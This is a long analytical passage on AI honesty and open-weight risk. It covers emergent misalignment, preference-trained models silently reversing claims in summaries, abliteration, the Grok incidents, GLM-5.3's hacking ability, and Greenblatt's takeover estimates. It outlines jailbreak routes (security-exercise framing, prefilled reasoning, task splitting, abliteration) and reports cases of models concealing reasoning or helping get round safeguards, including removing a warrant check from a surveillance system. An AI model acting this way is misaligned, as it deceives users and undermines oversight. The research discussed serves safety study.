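The Tibet figure is therefore more than three times the typical variation above the normal rate. Luck would be a poor explanation if CrowdStrike had tested only Tibet, but the most striking of 121 results is usually partly luck, and five answers to the same task aren't fully independent. Several sensitive terms pushed the results in the same direction, which is more persuasive. The model that rated the code agreed with a human expert on 91% of a sample of 85 answers, which is good but leaves some room for error.

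The cause is much less certain than the effect. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause, but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately taught R1 to write bad code for these groups. It suggests instead that political training led R1 to associate the groups with negative things, and that these associations affected its code.

This explanation is harder to accept given the results for a smaller model, which DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. CrowdStrike found that this model's code was often more biased than R1's, but Casademunt and colleagues found that it stated political falsehoods much less often than R1 did. If a habit of political lying caused the bad code, one would expect the model that lied less to write better code. A proper test would compare two copies of one model, only one of which had the political training.

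### What false answers teach

The explanation CrowdStrike suggests is called *emergent misalignment*, in which narrow training on bad answers produces bad behaviour on unrelated subjects. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) credits the discovery to Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on insecure code earlier that year and found that the models also behaved unethically outside programming. Other researchers have produced similar effects with mistaken medical advice, bad financial guidance and wrong answers in mathematics.

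Hu and colleagues asked whether such training also makes models dishonest. They needed to distinguish dishonesty from ignorance, so they first asked each model a neutral question to find out what it took to be true. Then they put it under pressure to say otherwise. In one example, a model that had acknowledged an investigation into harmful substances in a product had to sell it, and told the customer it was healthy. Write *M(x)* for the model's answer to the neutral question and *M(x′)* for its answer under pressure. The model counts as dishonest when

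M(x′) ≠ M(x)

A model that is wrong both times is mistaken but not dishonest.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on either correct or wrong answers. On factual questions, its honesty score was 56.9 after training on correct mathematics and 34.3 after training on wrong mathematics. For medical advice, the scores were 55.1 and 38.0. When asked to write disinformation, a model trained on insecure code scored 36.8, compared with 71.2 for one trained on good code.

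Training on bad data did not always make the model less honest. Training on wrong mathematics made it more honest on the disinformation task. On a separate test of deception, training on severely insecure code left the deception rate at 26.8%, almost the same as before any fine-tuning. The effect also varied between models. When 1% of the training examples contained bad medical advice, Qwen 2.5's honesty score fell by a quarter but Llama's by only 8%.

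Even so, this is better evidence for Musk's worry than CrowdStrike's study is, because the researchers controlled the training. Models that learned to give false answers about medicine then contradicted what they had just said. But the experiment didn't test whether training a model to refuse has the same effect.

The same research also counts against the view that restraint is only dangerous. Fine-tuning a model on harmful answers to uncensor it can corrupt the model well beyond the intended subject. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (Mushtaq, Ramakrishna et al., 2025) found that removing refusals on one subject could also reduce them on others, though it didn't test honesty.

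The spread may occur because different kinds of harmful answer depend on some of the same weights. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), researchers removed weights involved in one kind of harmful training before training the model on another kind. The second training then often caused less general misbehaviour.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the corruption as broad but uneven. They found that a model's internal activity before the training partly predicted which questions it would later answer badly. According to *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), how the corruption spreads depends more on the task than on the subject. A model that has learned to be a bad tutor in one subject tends to be a bad tutor in others, but is much less likely to become a bad critic.

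Another reason to doubt CrowdStrike's explanation is that answering questions about Tibet and writing payment software are very different tasks, so one would expect little to carry over. Some carryover is possible, since training models on insecure code has corrupted their ordinary conversation in other experiments. A more natural prediction is that a model which has learned to lie about Chinese history will also lie about other history, and this would be easy to test.

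### When safety training rewrites a document

Chinese political training is an extreme case. Musk's complaint was about ChatGPT, so it matters whether ordinary safety training also leads Western models to say false things.

Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, found that it can. They asked models to summarise documents that came in pairs. Both documents in a pair had the same wording except for the main claim, which was one the model would accept in one version and reject in the other. One version might report that a large study found a vaccine safe, for example, and the other that it found the vaccine dangerous. A good summary reports whatever the document claims, true or not. The measure is

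Gap = F(accepted claims) − F(rejected claims)

where *F* is the percentage of summaries that report the claim unchanged, with or without a clearly separate warning. A model that reports both kinds of claim equally well has a gap of zero.

Across 940 pairs and 22 model versions, the gap ranged from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Larger models usually did worse than smaller ones from the same family. For Llama 3.1, the gap was 7.2 points with 8 billion parameters and 26.1 with 70 billion.

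The most worrying results concern Tülu 3, an open-weight model whose developers published it at several stages of training. After the first stage of post-training, the 70-billion-parameter version faithfully summarised 90.9% of the unsafe or prejudiced claims and reversed the meaning of 6.2%. The next stage was *preference training*, in which a model learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better. After this stage, the same version faithfully summarised only 36.3% of those claims and reversed 46.9% of them without telling the reader.

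A public health worker who used such a model to track false rumours could read that a leaflet recommends a vaccine when the leaflet warns against it. Even if the vaccine is worth recommending, the answer would be wrong about what the leaflet says, which is what the worker asked.

Zahraei and colleagues suggest that preference training penalises a model heavily for repeating a harmful claim and only lightly for misreporting a document. That seems plausible, but safety examples can't be the whole cause, because a gap of about 20 points still appeared when the researchers ran their own training without them. Models may be learning that people prefer statements they believe.

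The size of the gap is also a poor measure of dishonesty, because refusals count as failures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, but on unsafe claims it openly refused 46.6% of the time and silently reversed the meaning only 1.3% of the time. Gemma 3 often reported the claim and added a separate warning. These models had safety training too, so such training doesn't inevitably make a model reverse a document's meaning.

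The models also left most politically contested claims intact. When asked directly for a summary, all of them reported at least 86.6% of claims faithfully in the categories for politics, moral and historical judgments, and unsettled science. The problem arose where a model had a firm view of the facts, so "politically correct" is a poor description of the problem.

Reading a model's reasoning didn't reliably expose the changes. Asking Llama 3.1 to reason first widened its gap to 40.7 points. When GPT-4o altered a claim, its reasoning typically covered structure and style and never mentioned the change. Researchers have also found that penalising a model for writing down bad reasoning can teach it to hide the reasoning instead of behaving better.

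### Models with the refusals taken out

If refusal training damages a model's honesty, removing the refusals might restore it. *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (Halloran, 2026) tested six models before and after two kinds of alteration: abliteration, which changes the weights directly, and further training that included some harmful answers.

Abliteration made little difference to accuracy. All six models gave slightly more false answers to questions about common misconceptions, with an average increase of 3.6 percentage points. The share of long-conversation summaries with factual errors fell in three models, rose in two and stayed the same in one. Average performance on general tests dropped by 2.2%.

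Further training did much more damage. False answers to the misconception questions rose by 8.9 points, the share of summaries with errors rose by 41.2 points, and general performance fell by 13.4%. The harmful answers may not have caused all of this, since most of the training examples were harmless and those examples also changed the models in other ways.

An uncensored model isn't necessarily less accurate, but Halloran found no sign that removing refusals through abliteration makes a model more truthful. This counts against the idea that refusals are a kind of lie that distorts everything else a model says. The evidence isn't decisive, because abliteration doesn't return a model to its state before safety training, and these tests measure whether answers are right, not whether the model is honest about what it knows.

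### Models that never saw the bad material

Leaving material out of the training data does not teach a model to conceal anything, but the model may then be worse at recognising what it should avoid. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, using text from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse.

The researchers trained several versions of Olmo, a 1-billion-parameter model, on the same amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of 4chan posts, from 0% to 25% of the total. Then they tried to make each version less toxic using a written instruction, *steering* (adjusting the model's internal activity as it writes), or preference training. The table compares the version trained only on clean text with the one trained on 10% 4chan posts. Scores run from 0 to 100, and lower is better.

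| Correction | Toxicity, clean text only | Toxicity, 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Written instruction | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |

The version trained on abusive text was more abusive than the clean version before correction and less abusive after it. With strong steering, 38.5% of jailbreak attacks succeeded against it, compared with 46% against the clean version. Without steering, at least 80% succeeded against both.

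Li and colleagues explain this in terms of how models store ideas. A model represents a concept roughly as a direction in a space of numbers. It has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions have to overlap. If *v_i* is the direction for concept *i*, with length one, its entanglement is

E_i = max |v_i · v_j|, over every other concept *j*

Entanglement is 0 if a concept's direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it coincides with one of them. If toxicity overlaps heavily with anger, for example, suppressing toxicity will also affect how the model writes about anger. In a very small artificial model, the researchers found that a concept with few training examples was more entangled than the others, and that adding examples reduced this. The Olmo versions trained on 4chan posts also had a clearer internal representation of toxicity.

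But strong steering made the 4chan version noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. With steering, the benefit peaked when 4chan posts made up about 10% of the training data, then shrank. Olmo is also very small, so researchers would need to check whether the result holds for larger models.

This is a reason to include ugly material in a model's training data, but it also supports restraining the model afterwards, because the version trained on 4chan data was worse until the researchers restrained it. The experiment is of little help in deciding whether to leave out dangerous biology, because it concerned attitudes rather than specific facts.

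### Grok

Musk has acted on his view through xAI's chatbot, Grok. Fortune (2025) reported in February that Grok had fewer guardrails than some competitors, which Musk said made it "maximally truth-seeking". It also had an "Unhinged Mode" that xAI designed to be offensive.

That month users found that Grok had instructions to ignore any source that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee's unauthorised change, according to an opinion piece that NDTV published. Grok had also said both men deserved the death penalty. xAI's chief engineer called that answer a "really terrible and bad failure", and the company then patched it.

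In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The news site ZME Science noted that Musk had promoted the same false story. xAI again blamed an unauthorised change. In June, Musk promised to fix Grok after it contradicted him. In July, Grok posted attacks on Jews and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI had to delete most of the worst posts, Fortune (2025) reported.

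Grok therefore failed both when it had too little restraint and when somebody at xAI gave it a political line. The instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk is an example of what Musk himself warns against. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) compares Grok's bias with CrowdStrike's findings about DeepSeek. However, a company can delete an instruction to a chatbot without changing the model's weights, whereas R1's refusals of requests involving Falun Gong are in the weights.

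Grok's record doesn't disprove Musk's theory, because Grok was never a fair test of it. A developer that pursued truth above everything would have let Grok go on criticising its owner. But the record does show that calling a model truth-seeking doesn't stop the people who run it from interfering, and that having fewer guardrails didn't make Grok reliable.

### Which behaviours the evidence condemns

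The case against training a model to state falsehoods is fairly strong. Such a model misleads the people who rely on it, and Hu and colleagues' experiments show that the dishonesty can spread to subjects the training never covered. Evasion deserves some of the same criticism because users can't see what is missing, but none of these studies tested whether evasion alone spreads in the same way.

They don't support the same charge against open refusal. Refusal has drawbacks for the user, as Hugging Face's investigators discovered, but there is no sign that it corrupts the model. Lacking knowledge doesn't make a model deceptive either, though it can make the model harder to correct when the missing material concerns how people behave.

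A developer who accepts Musk's worry can therefore keep a model's refusals and needn't move every safeguard into a separate classifier. It should train the model to say that it won't answer, and never to pretend that there is nothing to tell. It should also check the model's honesty after each stage of training, because Tülu 3's summaries went from mostly faithful to mostly unfaithful in a single stage. An experiment would settle the matter by training one copy of a model to refuse questions on a subject and another to lie about it, then comparing how honest they are about everything else.

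## What publishing a model without lasting safeguards adds to the risk

Refusing requests openly doesn't seem to corrupt a model, but anyone who downloads its weights can remove the refusals. How much danger this adds depends on the kind of harm. Published image models have clearly made sexual abuse imagery easier to produce, and published language models are now only months behind the best closed ones at hacking. Researchers have not shown that a published model has helped anyone make a biological weapon, but such a weapon could do far more damage, and nobody could take the model back.

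### What a company can do after release

In May 2026 an Anthropic classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to find mutations that would help the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, spread and evade the immune system. Such research can lead to better vaccines, but it can also make a virus more dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company investigated because the application suggested the researchers were civilians but placed the work at a military institute.

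Anthropic traced the request to an online platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company doesn't offer its models. The platform sent their requests through computers in the United States to hide their origin. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and warned governments and other AI companies. If the scientists had run an open-weight model on their own machines, its developer would have had no requests to block or accounts to ban.

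In another case, a researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block this kind of work, so the researcher used Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of the company's weakest models. Anthropic estimates that they gave mainly clerical help. A safeguard can therefore be useful even if it only pushes someone towards a weaker model.

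A company can also tighten its safeguards when it learns something new. Anthropic added stronger biological safeguards to its recent models because it could no longer rule out that they would help a skilled person do dangerous research. A developer that has published weights can't do this for the copies people already have.

A published model can become more capable after its release, which adds to the risk of publishing it without lasting safeguards. GLM-5.3, which Z.AI released in August 2026, uses the same 700-billion-parameter base as GLM-5.2 from two months earlier. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that, by Z.AI's account, all the improvement came from further training. Anyone with the GLM-5.2 weights, enough money and enough skill could have attempted something similar. A developer's judgment that a model is safe to publish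 therefore depends partly on a guess about what other people will later do with it.

### How people get round closed safeguards

The operator of the chikungunya platform returned within days. Within weeks, the platform was sending other companies' more permissive models the biology questions that Claude would refuse. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the operator described the job as reducing over-refusal.

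Claude's safeguards also let some doubtful work through. In about an hour, a reseller's customer used Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The classifiers didn't block the application because it was about weakening a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. Two projects on venoms and toxins went ahead largely unhindered because Anthropic had designed the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons, not to judge new research by professionals.

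Splitting a task into small pieces can also get around a model's refusals. When an Iranian group building spying tools asked Claude directly for malicious code, Claude refused nine times out of ten. It refused less consistently when the group spread the work over several sessions.

Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the scientists meant harm, and says the cases are not evidence of an imminent threat. It also withheld the names of the institutions, countries and techniques, so outsiders can't judge how dangerous the work was. The New York Times headline *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* is therefore stronger than the evidence. The cases do show that people doing research with possible military uses want these models and will go to some trouble to get them.

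Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer the strongest biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users. This would also suit its business of selling access to closed models. But Andy Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defence, told The New York Times much the same thing.

Account bans are imprecise. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. It received 398,000 appeals and upheld 42,000 of them, or about 11%. The ban total covers every kind of violation, so it doesn't measure how many dangerous people the company stopped.

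Both critics and defenders of restrictions can cite the chikungunya case. Critics can argue it shows that people who get a refusal go elsewhere, while defenders can argue it shows why the permissive models are the problem, since a refusal by Claude protects people only if every comparable model also refuses.

### How to measure the added risk

The case against publishing a model depends on its marginal risk, or what it adds to existing dangers. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed working this out by answering these questions:

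1. What is the threat? Someone has to specify who would use the model, and what they would do with it.
2. How much of this harm would happen without open models, given the web, closed models and older tools?
3. How well do existing defences already deal with it?
4. What evidence is there that open models make the harm more likely or more severe than it would otherwise be?
5. How easily could people defend themselves against the added risk?

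They also ask researchers to state their assumptions and uncertainties. In their own trial of the method, they judged the added risk low for finding software flaws automatically and considerable for making sexual images of real people without consent. The judgement about software is already out of date, which is a reason to repeat the assessment for each new generation of models.

The added risk also depends on what the model is compared with. Suppose each new open model makes some attack 5% more likely to succeed than the last one did. Each developer can truthfully say that its release adds little, but after ten releases the attack is 63% more likely to succeed. A developer that compares its model only with the latest open rival will miss this increase, so it should also compare the model with a world without open models of that strength.

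### Phishing and pathogens

Phishing and designing a pathogen show why the added risk varies by crime. Phishing is sending fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up money or passwords. Designing a pathogen is creating or altering a germ so that it causes disease.

| Question | Phishing | Designing a pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Who would do it? | Many criminals, mostly for money | A few individuals, groups or states |
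| Does it happen anyway? | Yes, constantly | Very rarely, because it takes skill, materials and a laboratory |
| What defences exist? | Spam filters, security keys, bank checks | Controls on materials, disease monitoring, vaccines |
| What might a model add? | Cheaper and more convincing messages | Advice that a novice couldn't otherwise find or follow |
| Can defences catch up? | Often quickly, and each failure is limited | Perhaps too late to stop an outbreak |

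A simple formula puts these answers together. The added harm in a year is

ΔH = A × (p₁ − p₀) × (1 − d) × H

where *A* is the number of attempts, *p₀* is the chance that an attempt would work without the model and before any defence, *p₁* is the same chance with the model, *d* is the share of otherwise successful attempts that defences stop, and *H* is the harm from each success.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose criminals make a million phishing attempts a year, the model raises their chance of success from 2% to 3%, defences stop 90% of those, and each success costs $1,000. The model adds $1 million of harm a year. Now suppose people make ten attempts a year to create a pathogen, the model raises their chance of success from 0.01% to 0.02%, defences stop half, and each success costs $1 trillion. The model adds $500 million of expected harm a year.

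The phishing losses would occur every year. The pathogen figure is based on one extra disaster every 2,000 years on average, so a decade without one would be almost no evidence that the model was safe. But if the model doesn't help at all, *p₁* equals *p₀*, and the added harm is zero no matter how terrible the disaster.

The formula also treats the number of attempts as fixed, although an assistant that doesn't refuse might lead more people to try. Nobody knows the real values for pathogens, so the most useful thing researchers can do is measure how much a model changes someone's chances of succeeding.

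### OpenAI's attack on its own model

OpenAI tried to measure the worst-case risks of gpt-oss before publishing it in August 2025. Most developers had tested only whether a model refused harmful requests as released. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, thought this missed the main danger, that an attacker can train the model further. They therefore trained gpt-oss further themselves, as an attacker would, using OpenAI's own training methods and assuming a computing budget in the millions of dollars.

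The researchers first removed the model's refusals by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusal rates fell to nearly zero, and the model stayed about as capable as before. Then they trained it to be as good as possible at biology, using a web browser and specialised datasets. They trained another version on hacking competitions.

The biology model did worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model on all but one of OpenAI's own tests, where it led by one point. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" danger level, meaning it would not significantly help a novice create a known biological threat. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, the altered gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The hacking version was also weaker than o3.

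Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss added little risk beyond that of existing open models, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. OpenAI was judging its own product, but the comparison probably exaggerated the added risk, because the researchers gave gpt-oss extra training and left the other open models as they were.

The result is specific to gpt-oss, which was weaker than a closed model that OpenAI already considered acceptable, so publishing it was a fairly easy decision. The same test could give a very different result for a model near today's frontier. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on one set of questions about biological attacks simply because it refused to answer them, so developers should test a version that doesn't refuse.

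### Novices in a laboratory

Scoring well on biology questions is different from helping someone do laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Together the tasks resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the researchers chose a virus that laboratories commonly use to deliver genes. They randomly assigned 77 people to have access to the web and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have access to only the web. The companies' safety classifiers were turned off.

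Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, although chance could explain that difference. The models were less useful for assembling DNA, where they often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

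This result is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out that AI helped. The researchers had expected about 19% of the web group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Because so few did, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Combining the results for all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI hindered people, to 2.62. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

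Suppose AI changed the chance of success in the invented pathogen example by the same factor. The added harm would be $210 million a year at the central estimate and $810 million at the top of the range. At the bottom, AI would slightly reduce the harm. The trial's results are consistent with all three. The trial also gave participants a laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would need to find.

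Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Their volunteers used models from mid-2025, had four hours of training in how to use them, and in 40% of cases never uploaded a picture of their work. Someone with a newer model and more practice could benefit more. So might an expert, who can tell when the model is wrong. The trial is good evidence that those models didn't give beginners a virologist's skills, but it provides little evidence about what a trained scientist could do with a current model.

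### How far open models lag at hacking

Hacking is easier to measure because it happens on computers, and here the trend favours open models. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 short security tasks, ranging from work suited to a technically minded beginner to problems for an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier.

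AISI also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Overall, AISI put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The result shows what a model can attempt, but because the simulated network had no active defenders, it doesn't show how often a model would succeed against a well-protected company.

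CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, similarly found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. It also found that GLM-5.2 was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

A lag gives defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers have an equally good model without restrictions. Suppose defenders with early access fix a fifth of the remaining flaws each month. The share that remains when the open model arrives is

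R = 0.8^L

where *L* is the lag in months. After ten months 11% of the flaws remain, but after four months 41% do. In this invented case, cutting the lag from ten months to four leaves attackers almost four times as many flaws to exploit.

Closed models may be helping open ones catch up. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suspected GLM-5.2 was an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They didn't prove it, and Z.AI didn't comment. If the researchers were right, the American models' abilities were spreading without their safeguards.

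GLM-5.2 also had weak safeguards before anyone altered it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the model refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks in tests by the non-profit SaferAI. But a developer can publish an open-weight model that resists casual misuse. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* reports that when CAISI tried public jailbreaks in 2025, DeepSeek's models complied with harmful requests 95% to 100% of the time. The American models, which included the open-weight gpt-oss, complied 5% to 12% of the time.

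### GLM-5.3

Z.AI held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Baptista and Chen that he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese company publicly citing safety as the reason for such a delay. Z.AI trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, but people who run the weights themselves can leave those systems out.

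A month later, Anthropic published its own tests. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compared the model with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April for selected defenders only. If the two models are comparable, those defenders had a head start of four to five months.

In the main test described in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026), each model made 410 attempts to turn flaws in Google Chrome into working attacks. GLM-5.3 succeeded 50 times and Mythos Preview 56 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a second test of 100 tasks that required taking control of a program, GLM-5.3 completed 4% and Mythos Preview 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 completed none. Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to find several previously unknown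 flaws in a browser and combine them so that a malicious web page could read files on a visitor's computer.

The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash produced an attack from known flaws after 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of its own work. At Z.AI's prices this cost $20.40.

Fasano and colleagues report that attackers could bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, depending on the method. As ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ* points out, the range covers three methods and isn't an overall failure rate. Pretending the request was part of a security exercise worked 64% of the time, and writing the beginning of the model's reasoning for it worked 92% of the time. Abliteration, which edits the model's weights to suppress refusals, worked every time. It cost about $4,400 in computing and had little effect on the model's abilities.

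None of these attacks worked against Claude with its safeguards on. But outsiders can't abliterate Claude, so the comparison reflects the difference between closed and open release as well as the quality of each company's safety training.

Anthropic has a financial interest here because it sells closed models and GLM-5.3 is a cheaper rival. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* notes that Anthropic is considering a stock market listing and released two new Claude models soon after its chief executive called for the industry to slow down. The article also calls the abliteration result unsurprising, since altered models are common on Hugging Face, and says that running an altered GLM-5.3 at a useful speed would take enormous computing power. This would stop most amateurs, but a criminal group or a government could buy or rent the hardware.

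Other testers support part of Anthropic's case. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and estimated that it was about four months behind the leading American systems. Irregular, an AI security research firm, tested the model on 13 complex simulated attacks. GLM-5.3 completed three at least once and refused none, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine out of ten in a separate set of tests.

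These results are compatible, since GLM-5.3 could match a closed model from April and still be well behind the best one in September. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that Irregular examined successful runs from a test of finding flaws in public code, and that in about 80% of them GLM-5.3 drew on code it had reconstructed from memory. This is a reason to be careful with the scores, because the model may have remembered some of the flaws instead of discovering them. Remembered flaws would still help someone attack a company that hadn't installed its updates, but they would be less useful for finding new ways in.

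Fasano and colleagues concede that GLM-5.3 can also help defenders, as GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article in the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, says the model made both sides of the debate more credible.

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that American restrictions can stop such models from spreading. "What's the alternative?" he asked Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*. His point holds for imitators, since a similar American open model would add little for attackers now that GLM-5.3 is available. But it doesn't justify being the first to publish a new ability, when attackers can't yet download anything equivalent. It also gives later developers a reason to publish whatever a rival has already published, and these small additions to the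 risk can add up to a large one.

### Harm that has already happened

These tests measure what models can do rather than how people have used them. The clearest documented harm from published weights is AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such material, identified nearly 3,000 illegal AI-generated images posted to one dark-web forum in a single month (*How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery*, 2023). It found that offenders could download everything they needed and then work offline, where nobody could detect them.

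Kapoor and colleagues' questions have fairly clear answers here. The crime existed before the models, but they let one person produce a large number of new images, including images of real children. A company that hosts an image model can block such requests and report the user. Once the weights are on an offender's computer, the remaining defences are the police and the websites where offenders share the images.

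The evidence on criminal use of open language models is less direct. For example, 10a Labs' count of malicious projects built on uncensored models doesn't show how many victims those projects had.

In the best-documented crimes involving language models, the perpetrators used closed models. Anthropic reports that a group linked to Russian intelligence used Claude while targeting more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When security software detected the group's malicious programs, the group's AI agents rewrote the programs until they evaded detection. Suspected members of the criminal group ShinyHunters used AI in a series of break-ins, one of which yielded millions of payment card records. A Chinese company used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles and talked to at least 25,000 people through them in two weeks.

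Anthropic knows about these crimes because it can read what passes through its servers. Developers of open-weight models have no such records, so the small number of known attacks with open models is weak evidence that they are safe and does not show that closed models are more dangerous.

In one of Anthropic's cases, a consultant who probably worked with Mali's intelligence service used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. At the consultant's request, Claude removed the warrant requirement from the part that compiles a file on any phone number. Anthropic banned the account, which ended Claude's help with the design, but the ban didn't affect the finished system because its AI models run on the client's own computers.

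## Weighing deaths soon against survival later

Someone could expect published models to cause deaths and still want them published, if publishing them also made a larger catastrophe less likely. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, quantified this trade-off in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025). He concluded that the benefits probably outweigh about 100,000 expected deaths a year. On his figures, though, the answer depends on whether publishing models changes the larger risk by a few thousandths of one per cent. Nobody can measure a change that small, or even be sure whether publishing raises or lowers the risk.

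### Greenblatt's estimate

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it said it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction, including biological ones. Greenblatt thought other companies had such models or soon would. He compared what would happen if somebody published the weights of one with what would happen if nobody did and closed models had good safeguards.

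Most of the deaths in his estimate come from a small chance of a pandemic. He estimates that COVID-19 killed about 30 million people, and thinks open models with this ability would raise the yearly chance of something similar by "somewhat more than 0.1%". Counting each death as $1 million to $10 million, he gets a yearly cost of $100 billion to $1 trillion. To offset that, open weights would have to make the world economy 0.1% to 1% larger than the same models would if they stayed closed. He doubts they would, so he would call the release harmful on these grounds alone.

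Greenblatt's larger fear is loss of control. He puts the chance of AI takeover at roughly 30% and expects takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20% of humanity, averaged over futures in which nearly everyone lives and futures in which nearly everyone dies. Open models could lower this risk because safety researchers outside the companies can retrain them and study their internals, and because the public can see what AI can do. He thinks these benefits probably outweigh the near-term deaths from open models.

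Yet he won't campaign for such releases, which he describes as "paying a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain. He thinks a company that published such a model would be acting aggressively unless an impartial body, such as a citizens' assembly, had made the decision. He also doesn't want people who worry about takeover to campaign against releases, partly because a fight with supporters of open models would be politically damaging. He would rather they press companies to keep their existing safety promises and be honest about the dangers.

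His reluctance is strange given that he thinks the releases would probably do more good than harm. It is still reasonable, because the gain is a guess and the people who would die never agreed to the trade.

### Checking the arithmetic

An extra 0.1% chance each year of a pandemic that kills 30 million people adds 30,000 expected deaths a year, less than a third of Greenblatt's figure. Reaching 100,000 would require an extra chance of about 0.33%, or an average pandemic that kills 100 million.

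"Somewhat more than 0.1%" would be an odd way to describe 0.33%, so the second explanation is more likely. The worst pandemics raise the average a lot. If nine in ten of the extra pandemics killed 30 million people and the tenth killed 730 million, the average would be 100 million and the total would be right. Greenblatt mentions that pandemic deaths are distributed like this. He also worries that one well-publicised attack would inspire others, as mass shootings do in the United States. But he doesn't show the calculation, and he calls the estimate quite uncertain.

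The figure of 100,000 deaths also applies only to models that give amateurs significant help. Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 35% chance that OpenAI's o3 was above the companies' danger thresholds, assuming a skilled user. The trial by Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit to beginners from models of that period, so the figure is not a forecast for any particular release.

He suggests several ways to reduce the number of deaths. Leaving virology out of the training data might cut it to a half or a third, and strict checks by companies that make DNA to order could remove most of the risk at this level of ability. If both worked as he hopes, the 100,000 deaths would fall to about 25,000 or fewer. These measures are worth taking whoever is right about open weights, and they would barely hinder safety researchers, since few of them need a model that knows virology.

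### The break-even point

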